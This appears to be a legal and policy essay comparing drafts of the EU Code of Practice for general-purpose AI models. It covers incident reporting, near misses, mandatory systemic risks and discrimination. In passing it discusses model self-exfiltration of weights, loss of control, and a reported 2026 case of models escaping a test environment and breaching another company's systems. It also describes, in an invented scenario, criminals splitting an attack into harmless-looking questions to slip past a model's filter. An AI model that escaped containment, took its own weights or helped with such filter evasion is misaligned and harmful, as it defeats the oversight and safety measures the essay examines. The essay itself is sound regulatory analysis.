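Measure 18 of the European Commission's first draft covered serious incidents "as far as they originate from" a provider's models but did not define "serious incident". The drafters asked whether to use the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which was written for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) rather than for the models inside them. They also asked when a model should count as having indirectly led to an incident.

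Commitment 17 of the European Commission's second draft adopted the Act's definition of a serious incident unless the AI Office issued other guidance. But providers were to focus their search on incidents that were "more feasible to identify", a list that included every kind of harm in the definition except breaches of fundamental-rights law. For example, if a hiring tool built on a signatory's model illegally rejected older applicants, the provider would have had to report this once it found out, but it would have had little reason to look. Some stakeholders objected to the passage, and the drafters removed it from the third draft, which made the rule stricter for the harms that are hardest to see from inside an AI company.

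Commitment II.12 of the European Commission's third draft also added a new category covering serious cybersecurity incidents involving the model and the "(self-)exfiltration" of its weights (the model's parameters). Exfiltration means that a thief, or the model itself, gets the weights out of secure storage. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention either event. A stolen model may not have hurt anyone yet, but if the AI Office hears of the theft only after the thieves have used the model, it has lost its best chance to warn others.

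In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept this category as "a serious cybersecurity breach", including exfiltration and cyberattacks. Its legal status is a little uncertain because the glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. A provider could argue that a breach without any of the harms in Article 3(49) is not a serious incident, and that the category only sets an earlier deadline for breaches that also cause such harm. This argument is weak when weights are stolen, since the glossary counts mere "access" by an unauthorised person as exfiltration, and the drafters are unlikely to have listed an event that would almost never qualify. The argument is stronger for other breaches, but the recital on interpreting the Code in light of its purpose favours reporting in both cases.

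Later versions also lowered the degree of certainty that triggers a report. The second draft required a provider to investigate any suspicion that its model was involved, but to report only "if the suspicion is confirmed". Under the third draft, a suspicion or a reasonable likelihood was enough for harm to people, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The final text extends this to infrastructure failures and cybersecurity breaches, so a provider must report whenever it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the event. This is one of the most useful changes in the commitment, because a company can rarely prove what part a chatbot played in a crime or a death.

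The final text also specifies that serious harm to health can be "mental and/or physical". This may only be a clarification, since the Act's wording already allowed both. The addition matters for models that people talk to for hours about their problems.

The threshold of seriousness still varies by type of harm. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible", so a provider might argue that a power cut repaired within a day doesn't count. But the definition covers any infringement of obligations to protect fundamental rights, apparently including a single unlawful decision about one person. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

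### How providers must look for them

Under the final text, the deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A provider that doesn't look for incidents may never become aware of them, so the effectiveness of the deadlines depends on the rules for searching.

The first draft required providers to set up processes and designate staff, but did not specify what the staff should do. The second draft gave examples of suitable methods, such as checking user logs for worrying requests, using watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) to trace text or images back to the model, and reading police reports and dark web forums. Providers could choose among these methods according to their business model, and were to spend more effort where the harm was more severe and the evidence against their model was stronger. The third draft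 kept most of these examples and still let providers choose among them.

Measure 9.1 of the final text makes two of the examples mandatory. Signatories must review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also help users, companies that build on the model and other third parties report incidents to the provider or directly to the authorities, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. For the other methods, such as monitoring a model after release, signatories only have to "consider" the Code's examples.

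The second of these duties probably helps most with the hiring tool, because the employer or the company that built the tool will hear from rejected applicants long before the model's provider does. A provider whose model anyone can download is in a similar position, because it has no user logs to check and depends almost entirely on what others tell it.

According to a recital, providers should have processes for recording relevant information before anything goes wrong, because the information behind an incident is often scattered and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider learns of the harm. The third draft included this passage as possible material for a recital.

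The drafters were less consistent about having providers plan their response to incidents. Under the first draft, providers would have defined in advance what corrective measures they might take after an incident and when. Some respondents thought this belonged elsewhere, so the drafters moved it into the second draft's rules on Frameworks. Commitment 9 of the final text covers reporting "possible corrective measures" but does not require a provider to prepare any. Another measure usefully requires providers to make someone responsible for managing the response, but it does not require a plan.

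### What a report contains and when it is due

The first draft called for "any relevant information" without undue delay. The second draft listed eight items, and the third added near misses as a ninth. The final text keeps nine items in Measure 9.2 and, like the third draft, requires only the first seven in the initial report:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
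3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

The other two items are a root-cause analysis and any related patterns the provider noticed while monitoring the model after release. The root-cause analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

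The required first report therefore became less detailed than under the second draft, which did not separate the root-cause analysis from the other items. This makes little practical difference, because the second draft already let providers note that they did not yet have certain information, and a company can seldom explain within days why its model gave a particular answer. The later texts still require providers to record what is missing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes this as a duty to report what is known.

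The second draft was more lenient in another respect. It let providers submit a report they had already filed under another law, such as NIS2 (the EU's main cybersecurity law), even if that report did not explain the model's role. The reporting commitments in the third draft and the final text do not include this option.

The largest improvement concerns timing. The second draft explained what "undue delay" depended on, namely how serious the incident was, whether it was still going on and whether the AI Office or others could do something about it. These are sensible criteria, but a provider that reported after two months could have argued about all three. Stakeholders asked for clearer timelines and suggested tiers. For the third draft, the drafters adapted the rules in Article 73 of the Act, which govern incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.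 The final deadlines are therefore mostly those of March 2025:

| First report due after | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days, as "grave harm" to physical integrity | 10 days |
| Grave physical injury that is not fatal | 10 days | 15 days |
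| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

These are presumably calendar days, since the final text writes "business days" where it means them. Both texts allow for exceptional circumstances.

Two small changes between March and July loosened the deadlines. The third draft would have given providers 10 days to report an incident that left someone paralysed. The final text reserves that deadline for deaths and allows 15 days for such an injury. The third draft also required providers to report "immediately", with the number of days as an outer limit. The final text drops that word, but the commitment as a whole still requires reporting without undue delay, so a provider with a complete report on the second day should not wait until the fifteenth.

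The final text also changed when the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents starts, in a way that helps providers but seems fair. The third draft counted from when the provider became aware of the incident itself. A company that read about a hospital hack in the newspaper and learned three weeks later that the hackers had used its model could therefore have already missed the deadline.

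After the first report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolution. The final glossary defines an incident as resolved when the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider initially judges this itself. Declaring an incident resolved early would end the updates but also start the 60-day period for the root-cause analysis, so the provider gains little by doing it. It could gain more by leaving the incident open, because the updates only have to add missing information "as available".

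Both the third draft and the final text allow a provider to report several similar incidents together if they happen in quick succession. The final text adds that the joint report must meet the deadlines for the first incident.

Providers must also keep their records for much longer than the drafters first proposed. The first draft's measure on incidents set no period. The second required at least 12 months, which stakeholders found too short, and the third required 36 months. Measure 9.4 of the final text requires at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. Investigators may need old records because some harms, such as systematic discrimination, take years to discover. The duty covers "relevant information gathered" under the commitment, so it does not require a company to store every conversation with its model.

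### Near misses

In the first draft, the processes for identifying, documenting and reporting incidents to the AI Office also covered near misses, although the introduction to the same measure mentioned only serious incidents. The second draft resolved this discrepancy by making reports of near misses "encouraged". The third draft dropped the encouragement of separate reports and instead required providers reporting a serious incident to include any known near misses that had preceded it. As a result, the AI Office would learn of a near miss through this route only after a similar event had caused harm.

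Microsoft went further in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, recommending that the obligation to track, document and report near misses be removed or at least made voluntary. It argued that the scope was unclear, that the Act covers only confirmed incidents, and that companies should spend their limited resources on those.

Microsoft's point about scope was fair. The third draft defined a near miss as a case where a serious incident "was close to occurring". A popular model may refuse thousands of dangerous requests a day, and if each refusal counted as a near miss, the reports would be useless. The legal point is weaker, because Article 55 requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents", and earlier failures of the same kind are plainly relevant to understanding one. The Act's definition of a serious incident also doesn't require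 the provider to have confirmed it. Microsoft's argument would have been stronger against the first draft, which covered near misses that never led to an incident.

The case for collecting reports of near misses is that they expose the same weaknesses as accidents, before anyone gets hurt. This matters more for systemic risks than for minor factory injuries, because the first actual incident could be a disaster. If an amateur gets past every safeguard of the biology model but fails in the laboratory for lack of equipment, officials would want to know before someone with better equipment tries. They could also compare companies' reports and notice that one trick defeats the filters of several companies, which no single company could see.

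The final text partly accommodates both sides. It defines a near miss almost as broadly as before, as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. A report on a serious incident must include patterns that the provider detected during monitoring and can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". A provider can therefore give a count of near misses instead of describing each one.

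Near misses also affect the provider's own risk management. Under Measure 2.1, a provider must consider information about them when it lists the risks its model might pose. Under Measure 1.3, near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable are a reason to review the Framework. If the review leads to changes, the AI Office receives the new version. An alarming enough near miss could also undermine the case for a model's safety and force an update to its Model Report.

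All these routes depend on the provider recognising how serious the event was. None of the three later texts requires the provider to report the amateur's attempt in itself. A narrower duty, such as reporting cases where someone got past all of a model's safeguards for a specified systemic risk, would have met most of Microsoft's practical objection. It is less certain that Article 55 could support such a duty, since the article mentions only serious incidents.

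### A cyberattack that fails

An invented case shows how much the four texts differ. On 1 June 2026, criminals start using a signatory's model to prepare an attack on a water company. They divide the work into harmless-looking programming questions, so the model's filter doesn't stop them. On 5 June they enter the company's office network with a stolen password, but its security staff lock them out within an hour, before they can copy any data or reach the pumps. On Monday, 8 June, the provider realises that its model was involved when the police show it the criminals' conversations with the model.

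| | Must the provider report it? | First report due | Required detail | Records kept for at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Yes, as a near miss | No fixed date | Not specified | Not specified |
| Second draft | No, only encouraged | – | – | 12 months |
| Third draft | Probably | 13 June | Seven items | 36 months |
| Final text | Probably | 13 June | Seven items | Five years |

The attack caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, so the second draft would have left the decision to the provider. Under the third draft and the final text, the answer depends on the cybersecurity category. The criminals got into a drinking water company's network, which looks like a serious breach even though it lasted only an hour. The provider could argue that a breach without harm is not a serious incident under the Act. That would be risky, because the AI Office could cite the five-day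 rule and the purpose of the Code.

If the provider reported the incident, it would use its first report on 13 June to give the dates, name the water company, describe the attack, identify the model and mention the conversations the police supplied. It would also state that it had closed the criminals' accounts, and might recommend that the authorities warn other water companies. The next update would be due by 11 July. If the provider improved its filter and considered the incident resolved on 20 July, the final report would be due by 18 September. The AI Office might learn only then, more than three months after the provider did, that splitting an attack into small questions defeats the filter.

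If the water company's spam filter had caught the criminals' emails and the criminals had never got in, the first draft would still have required the provider to report a near miss. The final text probably would not, because there would have been no breach. The wording leaves some doubt, since the final text lists "cyberattacks" among serious cybersecurity breaches without saying that they must succeed. But a rule that covered every failed attack would produce a huge number of reports, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended.

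### What the Commission has added since

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents with models that pose systemic risk. Its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, as MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) noted. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, which also binds companies that have not signed the Code. A non-signatory that fills in the template would therefore supply much the same information as a signatory.

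The template is more useful to a company that has decided to report than to one that is unsure whether it must. The European Commission (2025) addressed that question in more detail in its September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, which applies to high-risk AI systems and not to general-purpose models as such. The guidance may still influence how people read the shared definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the draft describes incidents as generally unplanned deviations in a system's performance, particularly those with actual or potential negative consequences.

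That description fits misuse badly. In the water company case, the model answered programming questions correctly, as its provider intended, so it is debatable whether its performance deviated at all. The third draft had the same problem because, for most kinds of harm, it required "an incident or malfunction" of the model to have led to the harm. The final text requires only that the model's "involvement" led to it, which clearly covers a model that worked as designed for someone who misused it. But if a provider insisted on the narrower reading of the Act, the Act's definition would prevail over the Code's wording.

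In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an in-house cybersecurity test and compromised some of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The incident fits the final text's cybersecurity category well because Commitment 9 covers a model's entire lifecycle, including testing, and the models broke into another company's systems. If staff had stopped the models after they left the test environment but before they reached Hugging Face or any model's weights, it would probably have been a near miss, which OpenAI would not have had to disclose unless the AI Office asked.

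## Which risks every provider must assess

Most of the duties described so far apply only to risks that a provider has identified. A provider that leaves a risk off its list need not test the model for that risk, set a limit for it or bring in an external evaluator. All four texts therefore name some risks that every signatory must assess, regardless of its own analysis. This mandatory list shrank from six risks to four. When the drafters removed discrimination from the list in March 2025, the lead negotiators of the AI Act protested in a public letter.

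### From six risks to four

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
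| Manipulation | Mandatory, with disinformation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | On a list of other risks | An example to draw on |

Some definitions changed in ways the headings don't show. The European Commission's first draft treated automated AI research as a separate risk because it could "greatly increase the pace of AI development" and lead to unpredictable new models. The second draft made it an example of loss of oversight, presumably because, as the drafters explained, capabilities "are not risks in themselves".

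The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This could happen through a model that creates or improves other AI models. Suppose a company's engineers use a model to do their research five times as fast while keeping the model firmly under control. The first draft would have required the company to assess the acceleration itself. The final text requires this only if the acceleration could lead to a loss of control, or if the company's own analysis finds that it is a systemic risk. This reduction has received much less attention than the removal of discrimination from the risks every provider must assess.

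The definition of manipulation changed in every round. The first draft also covered large-scale disinformation and misinformation. Its examples included "loss of trust in the media" and the oversimplification of knowledge. The draft would have covered even unintended harm, such as a popular model mistakenly giving millions of people the wrong date for an election.

The European Commission's second draft kept only large-scale manipulation that was specific to high-impact capabilities, such as coordinated campaigns to interfere in elections. The third draft required a distortion of behaviour that leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A campaign that changed people's beliefs without leading to an identifiable decision would have been hard to fit into that definition. The final text includes beliefs again, covering the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or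 beliefs", whether the target is the public at large or a few people who make important decisions. Because the distortion must be strategic, an honest mistake about an election date is still excluded.

The third draft was stricter than the final text in one respect. As a guide, it presumed a risk of manipulation unless the provider could rule out "without reasonable doubt" that products built on the model might use manipulative or deceptive techniques. Hardly any provider of a capable chatbot could have ruled that out. The final text has no such presumption but requires providers to assess manipulation anyway, so the change affects the result of the assessment more than the duty to carry it out.

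The two remaining definitions also changed, and the final text keeps both changes. The third draft broadened the category for biological and similar risks to include accidents as well as attacks. The second draft narrowed the cyber category from any risk related to offensive capabilities to only "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, so it no longer covers, for example, helping an amateur break into one person's email account.

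### How discrimination left the list

The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination caused by a model's own tendencies, for example when a model is widely used in high-stakes automated decisions. This risk category excluded intentional misuse, so it would not have covered an employer who told a model to reject women.

The European Commission's third draft moved discrimination to Appendix 1.2, a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The list also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression, critical infrastructure, the environment and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

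Measure II.3.1 required providers to consult the list of these risks "as appropriate". A provider had to select a listed risk for assessment if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Critics who called these risks optional were therefore only partly right.

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) supports the word "optional" by citing a note in which the drafters made "systemic risk tiers" optional for risks outside the mandatory four. The note was about tiers, the measurable levels of risk at which a provider adds safeguards or stops, and did not make the assessment itself optional.

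Losing the tiers still mattered because it would leave discrimination without a red line. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, pointed out that providers had to define an unacceptable tier, in effect a red line, for each mandatory risk. CDT also argued that the draft "actively dissuades" providers from assessing rights risks, because the condition about high-impact capabilities in Measure II.3.1 gives them a reason to drop such risks.

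### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" means

The condition comes from Article 3(65) of the Act, and the dispute is about how strictly to apply it. One way to understand the narrow reading is that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if it would largely disappear without the most capable models. The risk from the biology model in the earlier examples passes this test, because weaker models can't give the same help with dangerous viruses. The risk from a biased hiring tool probably fails it, because employers would switch to a weaker model that may be just as biased.

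The wording of Article 3(65) supports the narrow reading. It applies the word "specific" to the risk, not the model, and the word would be redundant if every serious risk from a top model counted.

CDT objected that this creates a "two-stage approach", in which a model must first cross the threshold for systemic risk and each risk must then pass a second test. It considered the second test unnecessary because crossing the threshold already makes a large impact likely. However, the second test follows from the Act's definition, so the drafters had to apply it in some form. The question is how strong a connection it requires between the risk and the model's capabilities.

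Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights in the part of its definition about significant impact on the Union market. A risk to those rights can therefore be systemic, but it must still meet the other conditions, so the mention supports the critics less than they suggest.

The critics' argument from reach is better. CDT noted that, under the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Article 51 also lets the Commission place a model in the class because it has an equivalent impact, and the number of users is one of the criteria. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, which could enter the class this way even though, by the Chinese company's account, it would fall below the computing threshold. If the Commission designated a model mainly because millions of people use it, it would be odd to ignore the harms that arise from such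 wide use.

Under the narrow reading, a risk could also stop being systemic just as it became more widespread. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A danger that only the best model poses this year may come from dozens of cheaper models next year, and it would then no longer count as a systemic risk. The mandatory list prevents this for the four risks it names, but nothing prevents it for other risks.

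The drafters could have defined discrimination as narrowly as they defined cyberattacks. Weak models can help with simple attacks, so the cyberattack definition covers only large-scale sophisticated ones. A similar definition of discrimination could have covered biased decisions that employers or banks would delegate only to a highly capable model, such as one that interviews and ranks applicants without human help. That would have kept the worst cases on the mandatory list without abandoning the narrow reading.

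### Recital 110 and the negotiators' protest

The critics relied most heavily on Recital 110, which explains systemic risk and refers to harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy that models can cause. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the Act's drafters took this passage "intentionally and almost entirely" from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 countries agreed for developers of advanced AI. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member, so she is well placed to know where the text came from, though she was also campaigning for a particular reading of it.

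This is probably the critics' best legal argument. If lawmakers had discrimination in mind when they explained systemic risk, a reading that almost always excludes it is hard to defend. But a recital can only guide the interpretation of an article, not override it. Recital 110 also presents discrimination as a risk that international approaches have identified as needing attention, which falls short of declaring every large-scale case a systemic risk. The Hiroshima Code asks organisations to "devote attention to" such risks.

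The lead negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. According to a summary by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators said that risks to rights can result simply from a model's large-scale adoption, not only from its high-impact capabilities. The news service MLex reported the legislators' "great concern" on 25 March 2025, according to a footnote in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025).

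The letter shows that people who had negotiated the definition did not share the drafters' understanding of it. This would matter little in court, because judges interpret the text that the legislature adopted, not a statement some of its negotiators made a year later. It was more awkward politically for the Commission, which could hardly claim that lawmakers had obviously intended the narrow reading.

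In the joint letter, civil society groups raised a more practical objection. The Code could serve as a model for the formal European standards that will eventually replace it, and a standard must specify where an investigation should start. They thought the third draft was unfit for this purpose because it included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". A weak provision could therefore outlast the Code and gain more legal weight as part of a standard.

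One of the weaker arguments, made by both the joint letter and CDT, was that the *International AI Safety Report* treats privacy and other rights issues as risks of general-purpose AI. The contrast with the Code was embarrassing because Yoshua Bengio led both the report and one of the Code's working groups. But the report uses "systemic risks" for broad effects on society that go beyond the capabilities of individual models, whereas the Act's definition starts from those capabilities. A risk can therefore belong in the report's category without meeting the Act's conditions.

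CDT also argued from the drafters' own criteria, citing research on prejudice against speakers of African American English. The research found that larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If this holds for the most advanced models, some discrimination does grow with capability, though that wouldn't make it specific to those models, since smaller ones are prejudiced too. The finding still undermines the assumption that bias is an old problem that will disappear as models improve.

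### Can other laws do the job?

The drafters gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted to focus it on risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, and they found that some of the removed risks, though serious, were "better addressed" through other laws. They named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT went through these laws one by one and found gaps in each:

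| Law | Why it may not reach the model's provider |
|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Many products built on a model are not high-risk. For those that are, the main duties fall on the company that builds or uses the product. |
| GDPR | It covers personal data, and authorities decide case by case whether a model itself falls under it. |
| Digital Services Act | Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
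| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. |

The first gap matters most for discrimination. A hiring tool counts as high-risk, so its developer must manage the risks to applicants. But a general chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries than men would usually not be high-risk, in which case the AI Act doesn't require anyone to test it for such advice.

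CDT went too far when it argued that the rules for high-risk systems would not capture a risk that stems from the underlying model. The builder of a hiring tool can test the model for bias, add checks or choose another model. But it usually can't retrain the model or inspect the training data, and CDT noted that the third draft gave such companies little information about either.

Leaving risk assessment to the companies that build products on a model also means that hundreds of them may have to discover the same flaw separately. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines and argued for safety standards for the engine. The comparison is imperfect because EU law also requires approval for each type of car, but that requirement supports checking both the model and the product.

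CDT's survey therefore shows that the drafters were too confident in the other laws. It doesn't settle the legal question, because a gap in those laws can't make a risk systemic under Article 3(65).

The drafters already knew the legal definition in December. The second draft listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" among the considerations they had used to choose the five mandatory risks, and they included discrimination, so they can't have thought then that the Act plainly ruled it out. The Act did not change between December and March. The drafters may have looked at the definition more carefully once they had more time, since they wrote the second draft in five weeks.

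#### What industry wanted

Companies had an interest in a short list because the third draft required at least one scenario of how the harm could come about, a set of risk tiers, thorough tests and usually an external assessment for each mandatory risk. Hugging Face objected to risks that the drafters had kept, complaining that the draft would "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". It thought this would be a particular concern for smaller organisations.

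Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues believed that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Their evidence was the result and an unnamed workshop participant's remark about reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. This evidence fits their explanation but also fits an honest change of mind about the law.

The rights groups had not been satisfied with the longer list either. The first draft still included discrimination, but CDT (2024) argued in its comments that the taxonomy emphasised "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" at the expense of proven harms to fundamental rights. The dispute was therefore partly about which risks to prioritise, and no reading of Article 3(65) could have resolved that part.

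### The final text: a duty to look

The final text keeps the four mandatory risks and adds a more demanding search for others. Under Measure 2.1, a provider must take three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. The list must draw on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
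3. It decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

For the first step, Appendix 1.1 gives examples of risks that signatories "will draw upon". They include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The examples concerning public mental health and the concentration of power are new. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, also describes these types of risk as the basis for the provider's list.

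This is stricter than the third draft, which required providers to consider such examples only "as appropriate". A signatory now breaches the Code if it never considers whether its model discriminates. Providers must also consider any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act.

The second step also partly addressed the critics' concerns. Appendix 1.2 now states that a risk may increase with a model's reach, which the third draft's version of this list did not mention. The drafters also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk. Discriminatory bias had been listed as a source throughout, under slightly different names.

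The old dispute returns in the third step. Appendix 1.2 divides the features of a systemic risk into "essential" ones, such as being specific to high-impact capabilities, and "contributing" ones, such as growing with reach. A provider that follows the narrow reading can therefore put discrimination on its list, find that it affects millions of people and is hard to reverse, and still conclude that it is not a systemic risk.

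The recital on interpretation is of little help. Under it, signatories in doubt should read Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of Article 3(65). The first criterion favours including widespread discrimination, but the second is the disputed definition itself. Under another recital, which invokes the precautionary principle, providers should consider how quickly people are adopting their models. That recital supports giving weight to reach, but it is unlikely to replace a feature described as essential in the appendix.

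The final text again requires providers to consider the risks that the third draft had made optional, but it does not restore the duty to assess discrimination fully. The first two drafts classified large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, while the final text leaves each provider to decide whether it is one for its own model.

### Discrimination and intimate images under the four texts

Non-consensual intimate images were never on the mandatory list. In the first draft, the drafters asked how the taxonomy should deal with them and with child sexual abuse material. In the second, signatories would "commit to considering" both, but the commitment on identifying risks only "invited" them to draw on the same passage. The two harms therefore took different paths through the drafts:

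| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: must the provider look? | Yes | Yes | As appropriate | Yes |
| Discrimination: must it assess the risk in full? | Yes, if large-scale and illegal | Yes, if large-scale and illegal, except for intentional misuse | Only if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Only if it finds the risk to be systemic |
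| Intimate images: must the provider look? | No | Unclear | As appropriate | Yes |
| Intimate images: must it assess the risk in full? | Only if it chooses to add the risk | Only if it adds the risk | Only if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Only if it finds the risk to be systemic |

The final text is less strict on discrimination than the first two drafts but stricter than the third. It is also stricter on intimate images than the first draft, which did not require providers to consider them.

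Suppose hundreds of employers use the hiring tool that illegally rejects older applicants. Under the second draft, the provider of the underlying model would have had to test for large-scale discrimination before release and decide what level of it was unacceptable. Under the final text, the provider must put discrimination on its initial list, but could then argue that it need assess it no further because older and smaller models also disadvantage older applicants. The AI Office might reply that employers let this model make decisions on its own only because it is so capable, which connects the harm to high-impact capabilities even on the narrow reading. The provider would then have to rebut that argument.

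The narrow reading is harder to overcome for intimate images. Suppose a signatory's model can edit photos, and users make fake nude pictures of their classmates with it. If models that anyone can download already do this, the provider can argue that the danger is not specific to the most capable models. On that reading, it would have no duty under this chapter to test whether its filters block such requests. The argument would be weaker if the model could do something that other models could not, such as turning one photo into a convincing video.

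Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave a good reason for involving the provider anyway. The model's provider is often the only one who can check and clean the training data, and a company that builds an app on the finished model can do neither. Researchers were able to find child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large collection of images used to train AI models, only because the collection was open to inspection, and most training data is not.

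#### Who can dispute the provider's conclusion

The AI Office is in the best position to check how a provider chose which risks to assess. The third draft required providers to document their selection of risks in the Model Report, and the final text requires the report to describe how the provider searched for risks beyond the four mandatory ones. Officials can therefore ask a provider why it left out discrimination, though normally only once the model is on the market.

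The AI Office can also influence the answer in advance by issuing guidance on the Act, since signatories must read the Code in line with that guidance. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office said that the meaning of systemic risk must be the same for all providers, including those that don't sign, and that the list of risks might fit better in its own guidelines. If guidance counted some forms of large-scale discrimination as systemic risks, signatories would have little room to conclude otherwise.

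Outsiders have much less influence. CDT criticised the third draft because it required external assessors to examine only the risks the provider had identified, and did not require them to look for any it had missed. The final text doesn't either. An external evaluator who suspects that a model discriminates can say so, but the provider does not have to commission a test for discrimination or grant access for one.

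An applicant rejected by the hiring tool has no right under the Code to challenge the provider's analysis. The applicant can sue the employer, and if the provider learns of the case, it may have to report it to the AI Office as a serious incident, even if the Code never required it to test for illegal discrimination. The provider must then consider the incident when it next compiles its list of risks, but it can again conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

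## Numerical targets, internal reviews and whistleblower protection

AI Office officials can't observe providers' risk assessments directly. To check that the assessments are done properly, they depend on figures they can verify, the providers' own reviews and employees who are willing to report problems. The drafters changed the rules on all three.

### The indicators in the second draft

In the European Commission's first draft, the chairs planned to support the Code's measures with key performance indicators (KPIs) as evidence of compliance. They had "a multitude of KPIs" in mind for severe risks, but left these for later drafts.

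The European Commission's second draft then proposed more than thirty indicators for the safety rules alone. Several set a higher target for evaluations that concerned the highest tier of risk:

| What the indicator measured | Target, highest risk tier | Target, lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations re-run every six months | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluations that are state of the art | 80% | 50% |
| Evaluations that someone has reproduced | 50% | – |
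| Engineering hours spent on bringing out the model's full abilities, relative to the company's largest non-safety project | 75% | 33% |

The drafters called the indicators preliminary. They later explained that some stakeholders had mistakenly read the indicators on internal responsibilities as compulsory. Missing a target would therefore probably not have been a breach in itself, but it would have given the AI Office a reason to ask for an explanation.

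The first indicator would have been easy to enforce, because an official would have needed only a list of the evaluations and the dates the company ran them. If the company had re-run 18 out of 20, it would have reached 90% and would have had to account for the other two.

The second target would have been harder to apply than the first, because someone would have had to decide which evaluations were state of the art. The second draft defined these as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. Nobody polls researchers about each test, so the 80% target would have depended on a judgement that a company could dispute.

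Numerical targets can also reward the wrong behaviour. A company that relies on four tests and repeats them all scores 100%, while one that relies on forty and repeats 36 scores 90%, though it repeats nine times as many. The easiest way to raise the share of state-of-the-art tests is to delete older ones, including any that still find problems. Counting engineers' hours rewards slow work, and the count means less once AI models do part of the engineering. Perhaps the worst idea was an indicator that a company's internal reviews should "yield a positive result", which gave reviewers a reason not to find problems.

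### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

The European Commission's third draft removed the indicators, and the chairs told stakeholders not to expect them in the final text. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) described the draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. This overstates the focus on results, because the Code still mostly regulates how a provider works. The main result it requires is that risk be acceptable, and the provider sets the limit.

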